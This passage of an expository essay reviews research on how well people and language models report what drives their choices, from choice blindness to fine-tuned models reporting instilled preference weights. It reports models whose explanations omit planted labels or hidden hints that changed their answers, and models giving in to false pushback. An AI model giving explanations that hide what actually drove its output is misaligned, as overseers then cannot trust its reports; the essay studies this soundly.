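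A researcher can plant a cause in a language model by adding something to its input. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) discusses two earlier examples. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's chain of thought can rationalise an answer that came from a bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that models followed hidden hints without acknowledging them. A chain of thought can help to produce the answer, unlike a shopper's explanation, which comes after the choice. But if a hint changed the answer and the chain of thought never mentions it, the explanation is missing part of the cause.

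Marioriyad and colleagues studied models acting as judges, which developers often use because human judges are slow and expensive. They asked six models to pick the better text in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to briefly explain each choice. Below the texts, the researchers added invented labels, for example dating one text to 1950 and the other to 2025, or attributing one to an educated author and the other to an uneducated one. Then they swapped the labels and asked again. A judge that based its verdict only on the writing would pick the same text both times.

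The results below are a selection. The shift is how many percentage points more often the model picked the first text when that text had the first label than when it had the second.

| Labels | Texts | Model | Shift towards the first label | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 | 0% |
| 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% |
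| 2025 or 1950 | Stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Factual answers | Llama 3 70B | 36 | 7% |
| Educated or uneducated author | Stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 | 13% |
| Human or AI author | Stories | Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 1.5% |
| Black or white author | Factual answers | Qwen3-235B | −3 | 46% |

Models rarely mentioned the labels, even when the labels had changed many of their verdicts. For factual answers, the average shift across all labels and models was 18 points, and the models mentioned the labels in 10% of their explanations. For stories, the average shift was 23 points, and they mentioned the labels in 2%. Labels for the author's sex had almost no effect, and no model mentioned them.

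Models also mentioned labels that made little difference. Qwen3 brought up the author's race in nearly half of its explanations of factual verdicts, though swapping the race labels hardly changed those verdicts. This resembles the students who credited word pairs that hadn't influenced them, except that Qwen3 may sometimes have mentioned race only to say it didn't matter. Qwen3 also mentioned dates, which did affect its verdicts, but we can't tell whether it mentioned them in the cases where they changed the verdict, because the mention rate covers all its verdicts.

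This experiment is better than the stocking study in one respect, because it could show whether the labels changed a model's verdict on a particular pair. The researchers had each model judge the same pair under both arrangements of the labels, with the temperature set to zero to remove nearly all randomness. The same test wouldn't work on a shopper, because having seen the stockings once could affect the second choice.

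All six models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so nobody should assume that current models have the same acknowledgment rates.

### Omission as ignorance or habit

A model that doesn't mention a label may be unable to tell that the label affected it. Or it may have the information and leave it out, because explanations of this kind don't usually include such influences. People who review short stories write about plot and prose, and seldom mention that the author's degree impressed them. A model that learned to write explanations from theirs would tend to leave out the same influences.

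The instructions in this experiment encouraged omission too. The researchers told the models to judge the answers by their correctness and clarity, and to explain briefly why the chosen one was better. The author's education doesn't make an answer better, so a model that left it out was answering the question as asked. Newell and Shanks made a similar complaint about the stocking experiment. The models also had to give their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to the verdict.

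Gemma mentioned dates in 46% of its explanations when judging factual answers but never when judging stories, although the dates shifted its verdicts by similar amounts (37 and 31 points). Habit probably explains some of this difference, since a remark about a text's date seems more natural in a discussion of facts. It seems less likely that the model can detect a date's influence on its judgments of factual answers but not of stories.

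Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model directly whether swapping the labels would have changed its verdict. Half of the questions would concern pairs where the verdict did change, and half would concern pairs where it didn't. If the model had merely been leaving the labels out of its stated reasons, it should be able to tell the two kinds of pair apart. A different model given the same texts and verdicts would provide the observer baseline, since any capable reader could guess that labels matter most when two texts are about equally good. Marioriyad and colleagues didn't ask this question. Their results show that a model's explanations are poor evidence of its standards, but not that the model has no access to those standards.

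Habit explains less with people, because Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers directly whether position had affected their choice, and nearly all said no. But the question was strange, and a shopper who was comparing pairs in order may have given the answer that seemed right to her.

### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden introduced a method that avoids some of these problems. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but on some trials they used sleight of hand to substitute the other photograph. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present the method as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which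 they thought no experimental programme had taken up.

People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. They usually went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. A man who had pointed to a dark-haired woman might look at the photograph of a blonde and say he preferred blondes. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. When the researchers later described such a swap as a hypothetical, 84% of participants said they would have noticed it.

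Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swap but were too polite to complain. The group also found that people explained swapped and genuine choices with similar amounts of detail, emotion and confidence, so a listener can't tell whether an explanation is true from how it sounds. Explanations of genuine choices may still be true. In both cases, a person may be describing what she likes about the photograph in her hand, and if it is the one she chose, those features may well be what attracted her to it.

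How many swaps people notice depends on what they chose and how the experimenter questions them. When experimenters reversed people's answers to a survey on moral issues, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes. Few people would miss a swap that gave them a rental contract for the wrong flat. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, found that people detected more swaps when an interviewer guided them in describing how they had chosen. This supports the view that people can learn more about their choices than they ordinarily do. Nisbett and Wilson had said that their studies didn't rule out accurate reports from people coached to attend to their thinking. But describing a choice carefully may also help people remember the face they chose, which would make a swap easier to notice without giving them more insight into their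 reasons.

Noticing a swap isn't clear evidence that someone knows her own preference, either. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if it came about through the wrong action. They were apparently checking what they had done as well as what they had wanted. A person can also notice that a photograph is the wrong one just by remembering the face, even if she has no idea why she liked it. Swaps can also change the preferences they are supposed to test. In later experiments, people's choices moved towards the face they mistakenly believed they had picked, and reversing people's answers to political questions affected how they intended to vote.

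### The same swap for people and models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried the swap on people and language models, using the same kind of material for both. AI developers often pay people to compare two chatbot answers and pick the better one, then use these picks to train models. Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of answers each. After some choices, participants had to justify their pick on a new page that showed only the answer they had chosen. On four trials, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice.

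Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One participant chose a sensible answer about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That participant's explanation was a clear confabulation, but most were not. Wu found that only 42 of the 200 justifications described the answer on the screen. Another 69 described the answer the participant had really chosen. For example, one participant praised an answer's detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which the displayed answer lacked. Another 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it." So in more than a third of the trials, people failed to report the swap but seem to have remembered something they liked about their real choice. The 91% rate of missed swaps therefore makes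 participants' knowledge of their reasons look worse than it was.

It may also exaggerate how many swaps participants missed. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer on the page wasn't the one they had selected. Nine people who never did this described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed at the time and carried on. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of their preferences may have been weak.

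Wu then gave 200 pairs to fifteen models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Each model chose an answer and explained its choice. In the next message, Wu praised it for preferring the answer it had rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Most of the models appeared to be far better than people at identifying their own choices.

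But the models had a much easier task. The context window still contained both answers, the model's choice and its reasons, so the model only had to compare Wu's statement with what it had already written. Wu's human participants had to remember which answer they had picked after it disappeared from the screen. If the screen had still shown both answers and the participant's own note saying "I chose B because...", as the models' context did, we can safely guess that participants would have missed very few swaps.

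In another version, Wu had the models give only the letter of their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu concludes that such models had detected the swap by matching it against their earlier text rather than by monitoring themselves. That is plausible for DeepSeek-R1, but only four of the fifteen models became significantly worse, one improved, and six hardly ever accepted the false statement in either version. Wu thinks the successful models reread the original answers. They may not have needed to, because their chosen letter was still in the context window and didn't match the one Wu named.

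DeepSeek-R1's own letter was there too, so it may have recognised its choice but taken the message as a request to argue for the other answer. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but said that the other answer was much better, the thirteen models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. This doesn't count against their self-knowledge, since someone can change her mind and still remember what she thought before. But it suggests that whatever standard produced the first choice had little influence on the second.

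A closer equivalent of the human experiment would remove or falsify the record of the model's choice. If Wu had deleted the model's first answer and asked which response it had preferred, the model could have compared the two again and given the same verdict without remembering anything. If Wu had changed the letter in the model's earlier message, the text would have contained no sign of the swap, and a model that relied only on the text should accept it every time. To object, the model would need some trace of its original choice inside the network. Lindsey's experiments are nearer to this, because they test whether a model disowns text that researchers have inserted as its output.

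### How far the errors generalise

These experiments show that people can be wrong about what influenced a judgment, especially when nobody would expect the influence. Many of those influences belong to standards in the sense used here, so the results count against the view that people know all their standards well. Maier's experiment suggests that people are also bad at knowing how an idea came to them. None of the experiments compares what people know about their goals with what they know about their operations. The shoppers knew that their goal was to find the best stockings because the interviewer had told them.

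The unacknowledged labels fit the suspicion that models report their standards poorly. But the labels don't support the idea that models report their operations any better, because nobody asked these models how they made the comparison. A model that copies human explanations would probably produce the same results, and so would a model with no access to itself.

We also can't use these errors to estimate how accurate self-reports are on average, because the researchers went looking for errors. Nisbett and Wilson said that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also said that they were bad at guessing which factors would matter, and that their predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. *The Accuracy of Verbal Reports About the Effects of Stimuli on Evaluations and Behavior* (Wilson and Nisbett, 1978) describes four such experiments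 more fully and suggests that people's accounts of why they act may be of little value as a guide to the real causes, which is a broader conclusion than a few selected cases can support. Marioriyad and colleagues also picked labels that a fair judge ought to ignore. These are the influences that a model trained on respectable explanations would be least likely to mention.

Suppose the woman choosing a flat correctly reports that she cares about rent, quiet, light and distance from work. The landlord has also baked bread before her visit, and the smell makes her slightly keener on the flat without her realising. An experimenter who had planted the smell and asked only about that would record a complete failure of self-knowledge. Comparing all her stated reasons with a long series of her choices would show that she was mostly right. Morris and colleagues made that sort of comparison and found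 fairly accurate reports. The participants who were very wrong about why they liked a job applicant were also right about why they thought her intelligent, in the same session and about the same file.

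## Comparing the weights people and models report with the weights their choices reveal

To find out how well people or models know what guides their choices overall, researchers ask them to choose many times between options that differ in several ways. The researchers work out from the choices how much each feature counted, then compare this with how much the chooser says it counted.

### Recovering weights from choices

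Suppose the woman looking for a flat cares only about quiet and space, and a researcher scores every flat from 0 to 1 on both. The researcher shows her many pairs of flats, A and B, and subtracts B's scores from A's. The standard statistical tool, logistic regression, assumes that her probability of choosing A depends on a weighted sum of these differences:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = w₁ × (difference in quiet) + w₂ × (difference in space)

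When z is 0, she is equally likely to choose either flat, and the higher z is, the more likely she is to choose A. The researcher wants to find the attribute weights, w₁ and w₂.

In this formula, z is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. Say that in some pairs A scores 0.5 higher on quiet and 0.5 lower on space, and she takes A 73% of the time. Then z is ln(73/27), or about 1. In other pairs A is only 0.25 better on quiet and 0.75 worse on space, and she takes it 38% of the time, so z is about −0.5. This gives two equations:

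0.5w₁ − 0.5w₂ = 1

0.25w₁ − 0.75w₂ = −0.5

The solution is w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2, so quiet counts twice as much as space. In a real experiment she might see each pair only once, and a computer would search for the weights that make her choices most probable. If she chose more erratically, both weights would shrink while their ratio stayed about the same, so researchers compare the weights' relative sizes and ignore their overall size.

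If she says quiet mattered 80 out of 100 and space 40, her report is exactly right. With more attributes, researchers usually calculate the correlation between the reported and fitted weights. Two attributes are too few for this, because the correlation could only be 1 or −1.

### People choosing homes and films

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 American adults, three in which people made choices and two in which others observed them. Each chooser made the 100 choices described earlier, between imaginary homes in two studies and between real films in the third. The films also varied in nine attributes, such as plot and dialogue. At the end of the film study, participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. The researchers told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards.

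Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers also described three shortcuts and asked how well each one matched what participants had done. The shortcuts were deciding on a single attribute and ignoring the rest, giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about, and considering only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Under the third shortcut, a home of 2,000 square feet has the same advantage over one of 1,600 as over one of 1,900. Used alone or together, the shortcuts give five choice methods. The sixth method uses none of them and adds up all the weighted differences.

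The researchers fitted all six methods to each person's choices. They had first tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose methods and weights they knew. The procedure recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
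| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Choosers who named the fully correct method (chance is about 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. These people could get a correlation of 1 just by naming that attribute, but excluding them lowered the average correlations only slightly, so they don't account for the result. The result also doesn't come mainly from people knowing which attributes they had ignored. When the researchers counted only each person's three most important attributes, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films.

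Experts didn't expect people to know their weights this well. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were furthest off, at 0.32. But the experts were right in predicting that 36% of people would get the choice method fully correct.

Their pessimism about weights probably reflects older research. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, but only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants did. If a researcher assumes the wrong method when fitting weights to someone's choices, the weights may be wrong, and an accurate report will then look like a mistake. Some of the apparent lack of insight was therefore probably the researchers' error. Earlier experiments also mostly used small groups of students,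 whose choices had no consequences.

The new task also made self-knowledge easier than usual, because a table named every attribute. There was no background influence like the smell of baking bread. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has listed for them.

Farber's undergraduate thesis, *What You Bring to the Table* (2026), found much less insight. 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied in nine attributes, then ranked the attributes. The top-ranked attribute matched the one that had most influenced their choices for only 12.9% of them, when guessing would give about 11%. People may understand their food choices less well than their choices of homes. But 27 choices are very few for estimating nine weights. Morris and colleagues had used 100 because their simulations showed they needed a large number. Farber also couldn't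 identify any systematic strategy for 53.8% of participants, so in many cases the inferred top attribute may itself have been wrong.

Another way to test self-reports is to see whether they help predict choices the person hasn't made yet. This test doesn't assume that the fitted weights are correct. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a computer infer people's preferences from their choices and describe them in plain language, then let people correct the descriptions. The corrections improved predictions of further choices about moral dilemmas (450 people) and films (449 people). People therefore knew something about their standards that the computer hadn't learned from their earlier choices, though they may have known it from past experience.

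### What paid observers could work out

Morris and colleagues tested how much an outsider could learn from the choices alone. They matched each of 421 new participants, the observers, with one of the original choosers. Each observer went through the chooser's 100 decisions, clicking the option the chooser had picked, and then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

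Observers' reports correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 on average for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the choosers' own reports. So observers could work out a good deal about how someone chooses a home, but the choosers knew more, and their advantage was larger for films.

This advantage may not come from introspection. A chooser may remember homes she has rented, or have long believed that she would hate a small one. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. People with more experience of renting homes or choosing films didn't give more accurate reports, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser demographically. These checks make the alternative less likely but don't rule it out, because people of the same age and background can hold different beliefs about themselves. The observers were also at a disadvantage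 because they had to keep track of 100 choices in their heads. A more skilful outsider would have done better, and a computer running the regression would have found the fitted weights exactly.

Participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' tests of attention and reasoning reliably predicted who would be accurate, and neither did their questionnaires, including one about how much insight participants thought they had into themselves, so feeling that you understand your own choices seems to be a poor guide to whether you do.

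### Do people know their weights better than their method?

The correlation of 0.80 for weights and the 35% correct for methods are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't clearly support the human half of the contrast, which predicts that people know their standards better than their operations. Reported weights that are nearly right can still produce a high correlation, while a person who was right about only two of the three shortcuts was counted as having named the wrong method. Someone with a 70% chance of being right about each shortcut, independently of the others, would get all three right only 34% of the time.

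Morris and colleagues also measured how strongly reports followed the fitted values in standardised units, which makes the comparison fairer. Reports still followed the fitted values more strongly for weights than for shortcuts, though the difference is smaller on this scale. In the three studies, the figures were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.52 for weights and 0.22, 0.25 and 0.27 for shortcuts. Leaving out people who used a single attribute reduced the figures for weights to 0.44, 0.58 and 0.43.

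Some of the remaining difference may come from the measurements. The computer identified methods less reliably than weights even for simulated choosers, which followed their method consistently. Real people may have switched methods partway through. They also had to recognise their method in an abstract description, whereas a question about weights, such as "How much did you care about traffic?", is easy to understand.

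Choosers' advantage over observers was almost the same for weights as for shortcuts. For homes, choosers' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in the fitted values as observers' reports did, for both weights and shortcuts. For films, they explained about five times as much for both. Choosers described their weights more accurately than their shortcuts, but observers also described the choosers' weights more accurately, without any access to the choosers' minds. The results therefore support the human half of the contrast as a claim about accuracy, but they give little support to the idea that people have more privileged access to their standards than to their operations.

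### Giving a model preferences and asking about them

Morris also helped to adapt the method for language models. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each making a different kind of purchase. For example, the model might have to imagine it was Macbeth choosing a flat. Each purchase involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight, so that floor area might count 2.3 times as much as natural light. They never told the models these weights. Each training example showed only two options and the character's choice.

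The researchers used each model's later choices to estimate the weights it had learned. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The models couldn't have produced these reports from general beliefs about what people like, because the weights were random and could just as easily make Macbeth dislike natural light. They also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, which weren't in the context window. These reports are therefore better evidence of self-knowledge than a model's account of its ordinary preferences would be.

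The researchers asked about the tastes of characters such as Macbeth, rather than the models' own tastes, partly because developers had trained the models to deny having preferences. They got similar results when they later told models to make their own choices.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models further on examples of accurate reports about some of the characters and tested them on the others. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The training also improved the models' reports about 100 new characters for whom the researchers had instilled no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. For these characters, the correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights their choices revealed rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

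The results for native weights are harder to interpret. A model choosing for Jean Valjean probably relies on common sense about what he would like, and another model could use the same common sense to describe those choices without access to the first model. Training could also have improved the scores by teaching the models to use the rating scale more consistently. To show that training improved access, the researchers would have needed to compare each model with another that had learned to report in the same way.

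### One piece of training, two possible effects

Fine-tuning may also have given the models both a tendency to choose in a certain way and a separate, stored description of that tendency. Plunkett and colleagues call the description "cached self-knowledge". Someone who learns from examples which loan applications to approve might develop a habit of approving certain ones and, separately, a belief about the bank's priorities. The belief could be correct even if she never used it when deciding. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes this as a general problem for experiments that change a model and then ask it about the change.

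In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose internal computations they could examine. They trained five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on the choices of 100 characters and never on reports. All five models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), came to report its new weights accurately.

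That model learned to choose according to the intended weights long before it could describe its choices accurately. Early in training, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights its choices revealed. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. In two of the smaller models, the final correlation between reports and revealed weights was negative, so their reports were worse than random guesses. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

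They also tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. Again, only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, ever reported its weights well. It did so in only some training runs, although it chose equally well in the others. These results show that a model can follow a standard consistently without being able to report it, and that small changes in training can determine whether the model can report it.

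To find out why, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair. They then estimated how much each of the parts added in training contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a measure where 1 means the two tasks relied on these parts in the same proportions, the average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. Reporting depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

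The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if training stores it early enough in the network for the parts that put it into words to use it. In another experiment that supports this, a mid-sized Qwen3 model with 40 layers reported its preferences poorly after they trained all of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

These findings make it less likely that the accurate models relied on a stored description unconnected to their choices. The evidence applies to groups of models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped too much to classify any single model with confidence. It also doesn't show that a model observes itself deciding, since the model may use the same stored preference both to choose and to describe what it prefers. But knowing a standard may require no more than that. The woman choosing a flat,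 for example, can know that she cares about quiet without going back over any of her decisions.

### What training in self-report teaches

Two other studies from 2026 asked models whether a change to the question would change their answer. Nobody asked a similar question of the models that judged labelled texts in the previous section. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to say, for example, whether it would give the same answer if someone removed a hint. The answers it was trained to give described its behaviour before training, and some became false because training changed that behaviour.

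Where the model's old and new behaviour differed, its explanations fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgments about who was to blame in a personal dispute, and 63% for refusals of requests. If the model had only memorised the training data, it would have kept describing its old behaviour. The researchers also used training to keep the model's behaviour close to what it had been. Without that, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

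Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also used reinforcement learning to improve answers to questions of this kind in three families of open models. The improvement carried over to some tasks the models hadn't trained on, but it didn't consistently come from privileged access. Training can connect a model's reports to its own behaviour, as Guo and colleagues found, but a rise in accuracy, including the gains Plunkett and colleagues found, doesn't show that it has.

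### Naming the attribute that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested preferences that nobody had deliberately instilled. They asked models to choose between two drugs, public policies or pieces of software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep to the treatment. Neither option was better on every attribute, so the model always had to make a trade-off. It gave its choice and said which single attribute had mattered most.

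The researchers tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B. For each model, setting and subject, they fitted a logistic regression to choices on 400 problems and used it to predict choices on another 100. They varied the order of the attributes and swapped the two options' positions to keep the layout from distorting the weights.

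They also used the regression to estimate which attribute had driven each choice. They multiplied each attribute's weight by the difference between the options on that attribute, and took the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as the driver. In the earlier example, a flat that is 0.5 better on quiet and 0.5 worse on space gains 4 × 0.5 = 2 from quiet and loses 2 × 0.5 = 1 for space, so quiet is the driver.

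The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices, compared with 69.2% for a rule that weighted all four attributes equally. The attribute a model said drove its choice matched the one inferred from its choices only 61.0% of the time. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, so they weren't picking attributes arbitrarily.

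The difference between 80.4% and 61.0% exaggerates how poor the reports were. The inferred driver was an attribute that favoured the option the regression predicted. When that prediction was wrong, a model that sensibly named an attribute favouring its actual choice would be marked wrong, so even a perfectly self-aware model could score only about 80%.

Many other mismatches came from cases where two attributes contributed almost equally. In a separate analysis, the researchers inferred the driver from the option the model actually chose. The model named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, compared with only 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

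But 61.0% isn't clearly good either, because an outsider could score quite well by guessing. The chosen option was often better on only one or two of the four attributes. If the three ratings were equally common, a rough calculation suggests that someone who knew the model's choice and named one of its advantages at random would match the inferred driver a little over half the time. Freedman and Toni also asked a fresh copy of each model, which hadn't made the choice, to rate how decisive each attribute was. Its top-rated attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. So the models had no visible advantage from having just made the choice, though the fresh copy may have had access to the same standards.

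Freedman and Toni also checked whether the inferred driver or the named attribute had more influence on the choice. In 314 cases where the two differed, they removed one attribute at a time and asked the model to choose again. Removing the inferred driver changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. Setting the attribute to "medium" for both options instead of removing it gave similar results (59.6% and 30.6%). So when a model's report disagreed with the regression, the regression usually identified the more influential attribute. The named attributes may have had some influence too, but some of the 36.0% was probably chance, because these models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question or rearranged the options.

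Extended reasoning made the reports match the inferred driver more often in three of the four models, for every subject. For example, GPT-5-nano's score on policies rose from 55.4% to 75.0%. This fits Ericsson and Simon's theory, because a model that compares the options in writing can look back at what it wrote before naming an attribute. The fourth model, Ministral, got worse, but its versions with and without extended reasoning were trained differently.

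### Why the human and model figures can't be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues point out that their trained models reached about the highest accuracy found in people. But the studies of models and people measured different things, so this doesn't show that the models know their standards as well as people do.

| Study | Who reported | Attributes | Source of the preferences | Result | How the researchers calculated it |
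|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | People choosing homes | 9 | Their own | 0.80 and 0.86 | Average of each person's correlation |
| Plunkett and colleagues, before report training | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | Random, instilled by fine-tuning | 0.54 and 0.50 | One correlation across all characters |
| Plunkett and colleagues, before report training | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | The models' own | 0.46 and 0.40 | One correlation across all characters |
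| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 5 | Random, instilled by fine-tuning | 0.83 | Average of each character's correlation |
| Freedman and Toni | Four models in two settings each | 4 | The models' own | 61.0% | Share of answers that named the inferred driver |

People's preferences are fairly predictable, which makes them easier to report. Most people want a bigger home in a quieter place, and the observers reached a correlation of 0.63 partly by knowing things like this. Common sense doesn't help with random weights, so a correlation of 0.54 may be more impressive for a model than for a person. About half of the people choosing homes also had only one attribute to report, while a model with random weights usually had five that mattered.

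The correlations aren't equivalent either. Suppose a model ranks the attributes correctly for every character but uses a wide range of numbers for Macbeth and a narrow one for Prometheus. This wouldn't lower an average of separate correlations for each character, but it would lower a single correlation across all the characters. The models had also been trained on many examples of the same kind of choice, whereas the people brought preferences from their own lives. To compare people with models properly, researchers would have to give both the same options and questions, and score them the same way.

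### Standards or processes?

Morris et al. and Plunkett et al. both describe attribute weights as part of a decision process, but here weights count as standards and only the choice method counts as an operation.

Whether the results support the suspected contrast depends on whether weights are classed as standards or processes. If they are standards, people's accurate reports fit the idea that people know their standards well, but the models' moderately accurate reports count against the idea that models have little access to theirs. If they are processes, the results suggest that people know their processes better than Nisbett and Wilson thought, and that models can report some of their operational details.

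Weights make more sense as standards than as processes, because two people could have the same weights and combine them by different methods. The distinction may be less clear inside a neural network, because nobody has shown that these weights exist separately from the computation that combines them. A fitted weight summarises how a person or model tends to choose, and need not correspond to a number stored anywhere.

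On this reading, the experiments with models can't show whether models report their operations better or worse than their standards, because researchers didn't ask the models what method they had used. Researchers could find out by training models to use a particular method, as Plunkett and colleagues trained them to use particular weights. They could train one copy of a model to decide by a single attribute and another to add up all five, then ask each copy, in a new conversation, how it chooses.

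## Asking how a skill or calculation was carried out

Researchers can test a person's or model's account of how they did a task more directly when the task leaves a record to compare it with. A computer can log the path of a hand or the timing of each keystroke, and engineers can trace part of what a network computes. The time someone takes to finish a sum is also evidence of how they did it, because sums with more steps take longer.

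### Steering a hidden hand

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, had 13 people draw lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to the left or right. When the line drifted right, people had to steer left to make it look straight, and they consistently did.

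After each trial, the researchers asked people which way their hand had moved. On the tilted trials, people greatly underestimated how far their hand had strayed from straight ahead, and nine of the 13 misjudged which side it had gone to. Because a direction can be hard to put into words, the researchers ran another session in which people closed their eyes and drew the direction they thought their hand had taken, but they were still inaccurate.

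These people knew they were trying to draw a straight line, and they could see that they had drawn one. They seem to have concluded that their hand had moved straight too, which is normally a safe assumption because a drawn line usually follows the hand's path.

People do notice larger distortions. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, people walked in virtual reality and judged whether the movement they saw was their own. On average, they began to reject the movement when it deviated by about 15 degrees, and at 30 degrees they accepted it only 6% of the time. Fourneret and Jeannerod's largest tilt was 10 degrees, so they may have tested only the range in which people accept the movement they see as their own.

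People may also know more about their movements than they can describe. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (Pereira, Skiba and colleagues, 2021), 31 people used a joystick to steer a cursor to a target. On most trials, the computer rotated the cursor's path by about 20 degrees. People corrected for this whether or not they noticed it. They reported 67% of the rotations and wrongly reported one on 17% of the trials without a rotation.

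Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. When they said there had been no rotation, they were less confident the further the cursor had strayed, including on trials where they had missed a real rotation. Pereira and colleagues used a measure on which 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the information behind the original answer. Participants scored 0.99 when they reported a rotation and 0.96 when they didn't.

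Pereira and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that people monitor their movements poorly. But the cursor was on the screen, so an onlooker could have become doubtful for the same reason. There is better evidence of inside knowledge in the fact that participants caught 67% of the rotations, while a rule based only on the cursor's largest error would have caught 42%. Participants must have used something else, perhaps the feel of the joystick, but possibly other features of the cursor's visible path. Either way, they showed only that they could sense when something was wrong, not that they could say what their hand had done.

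### Typing without knowing where the keys are

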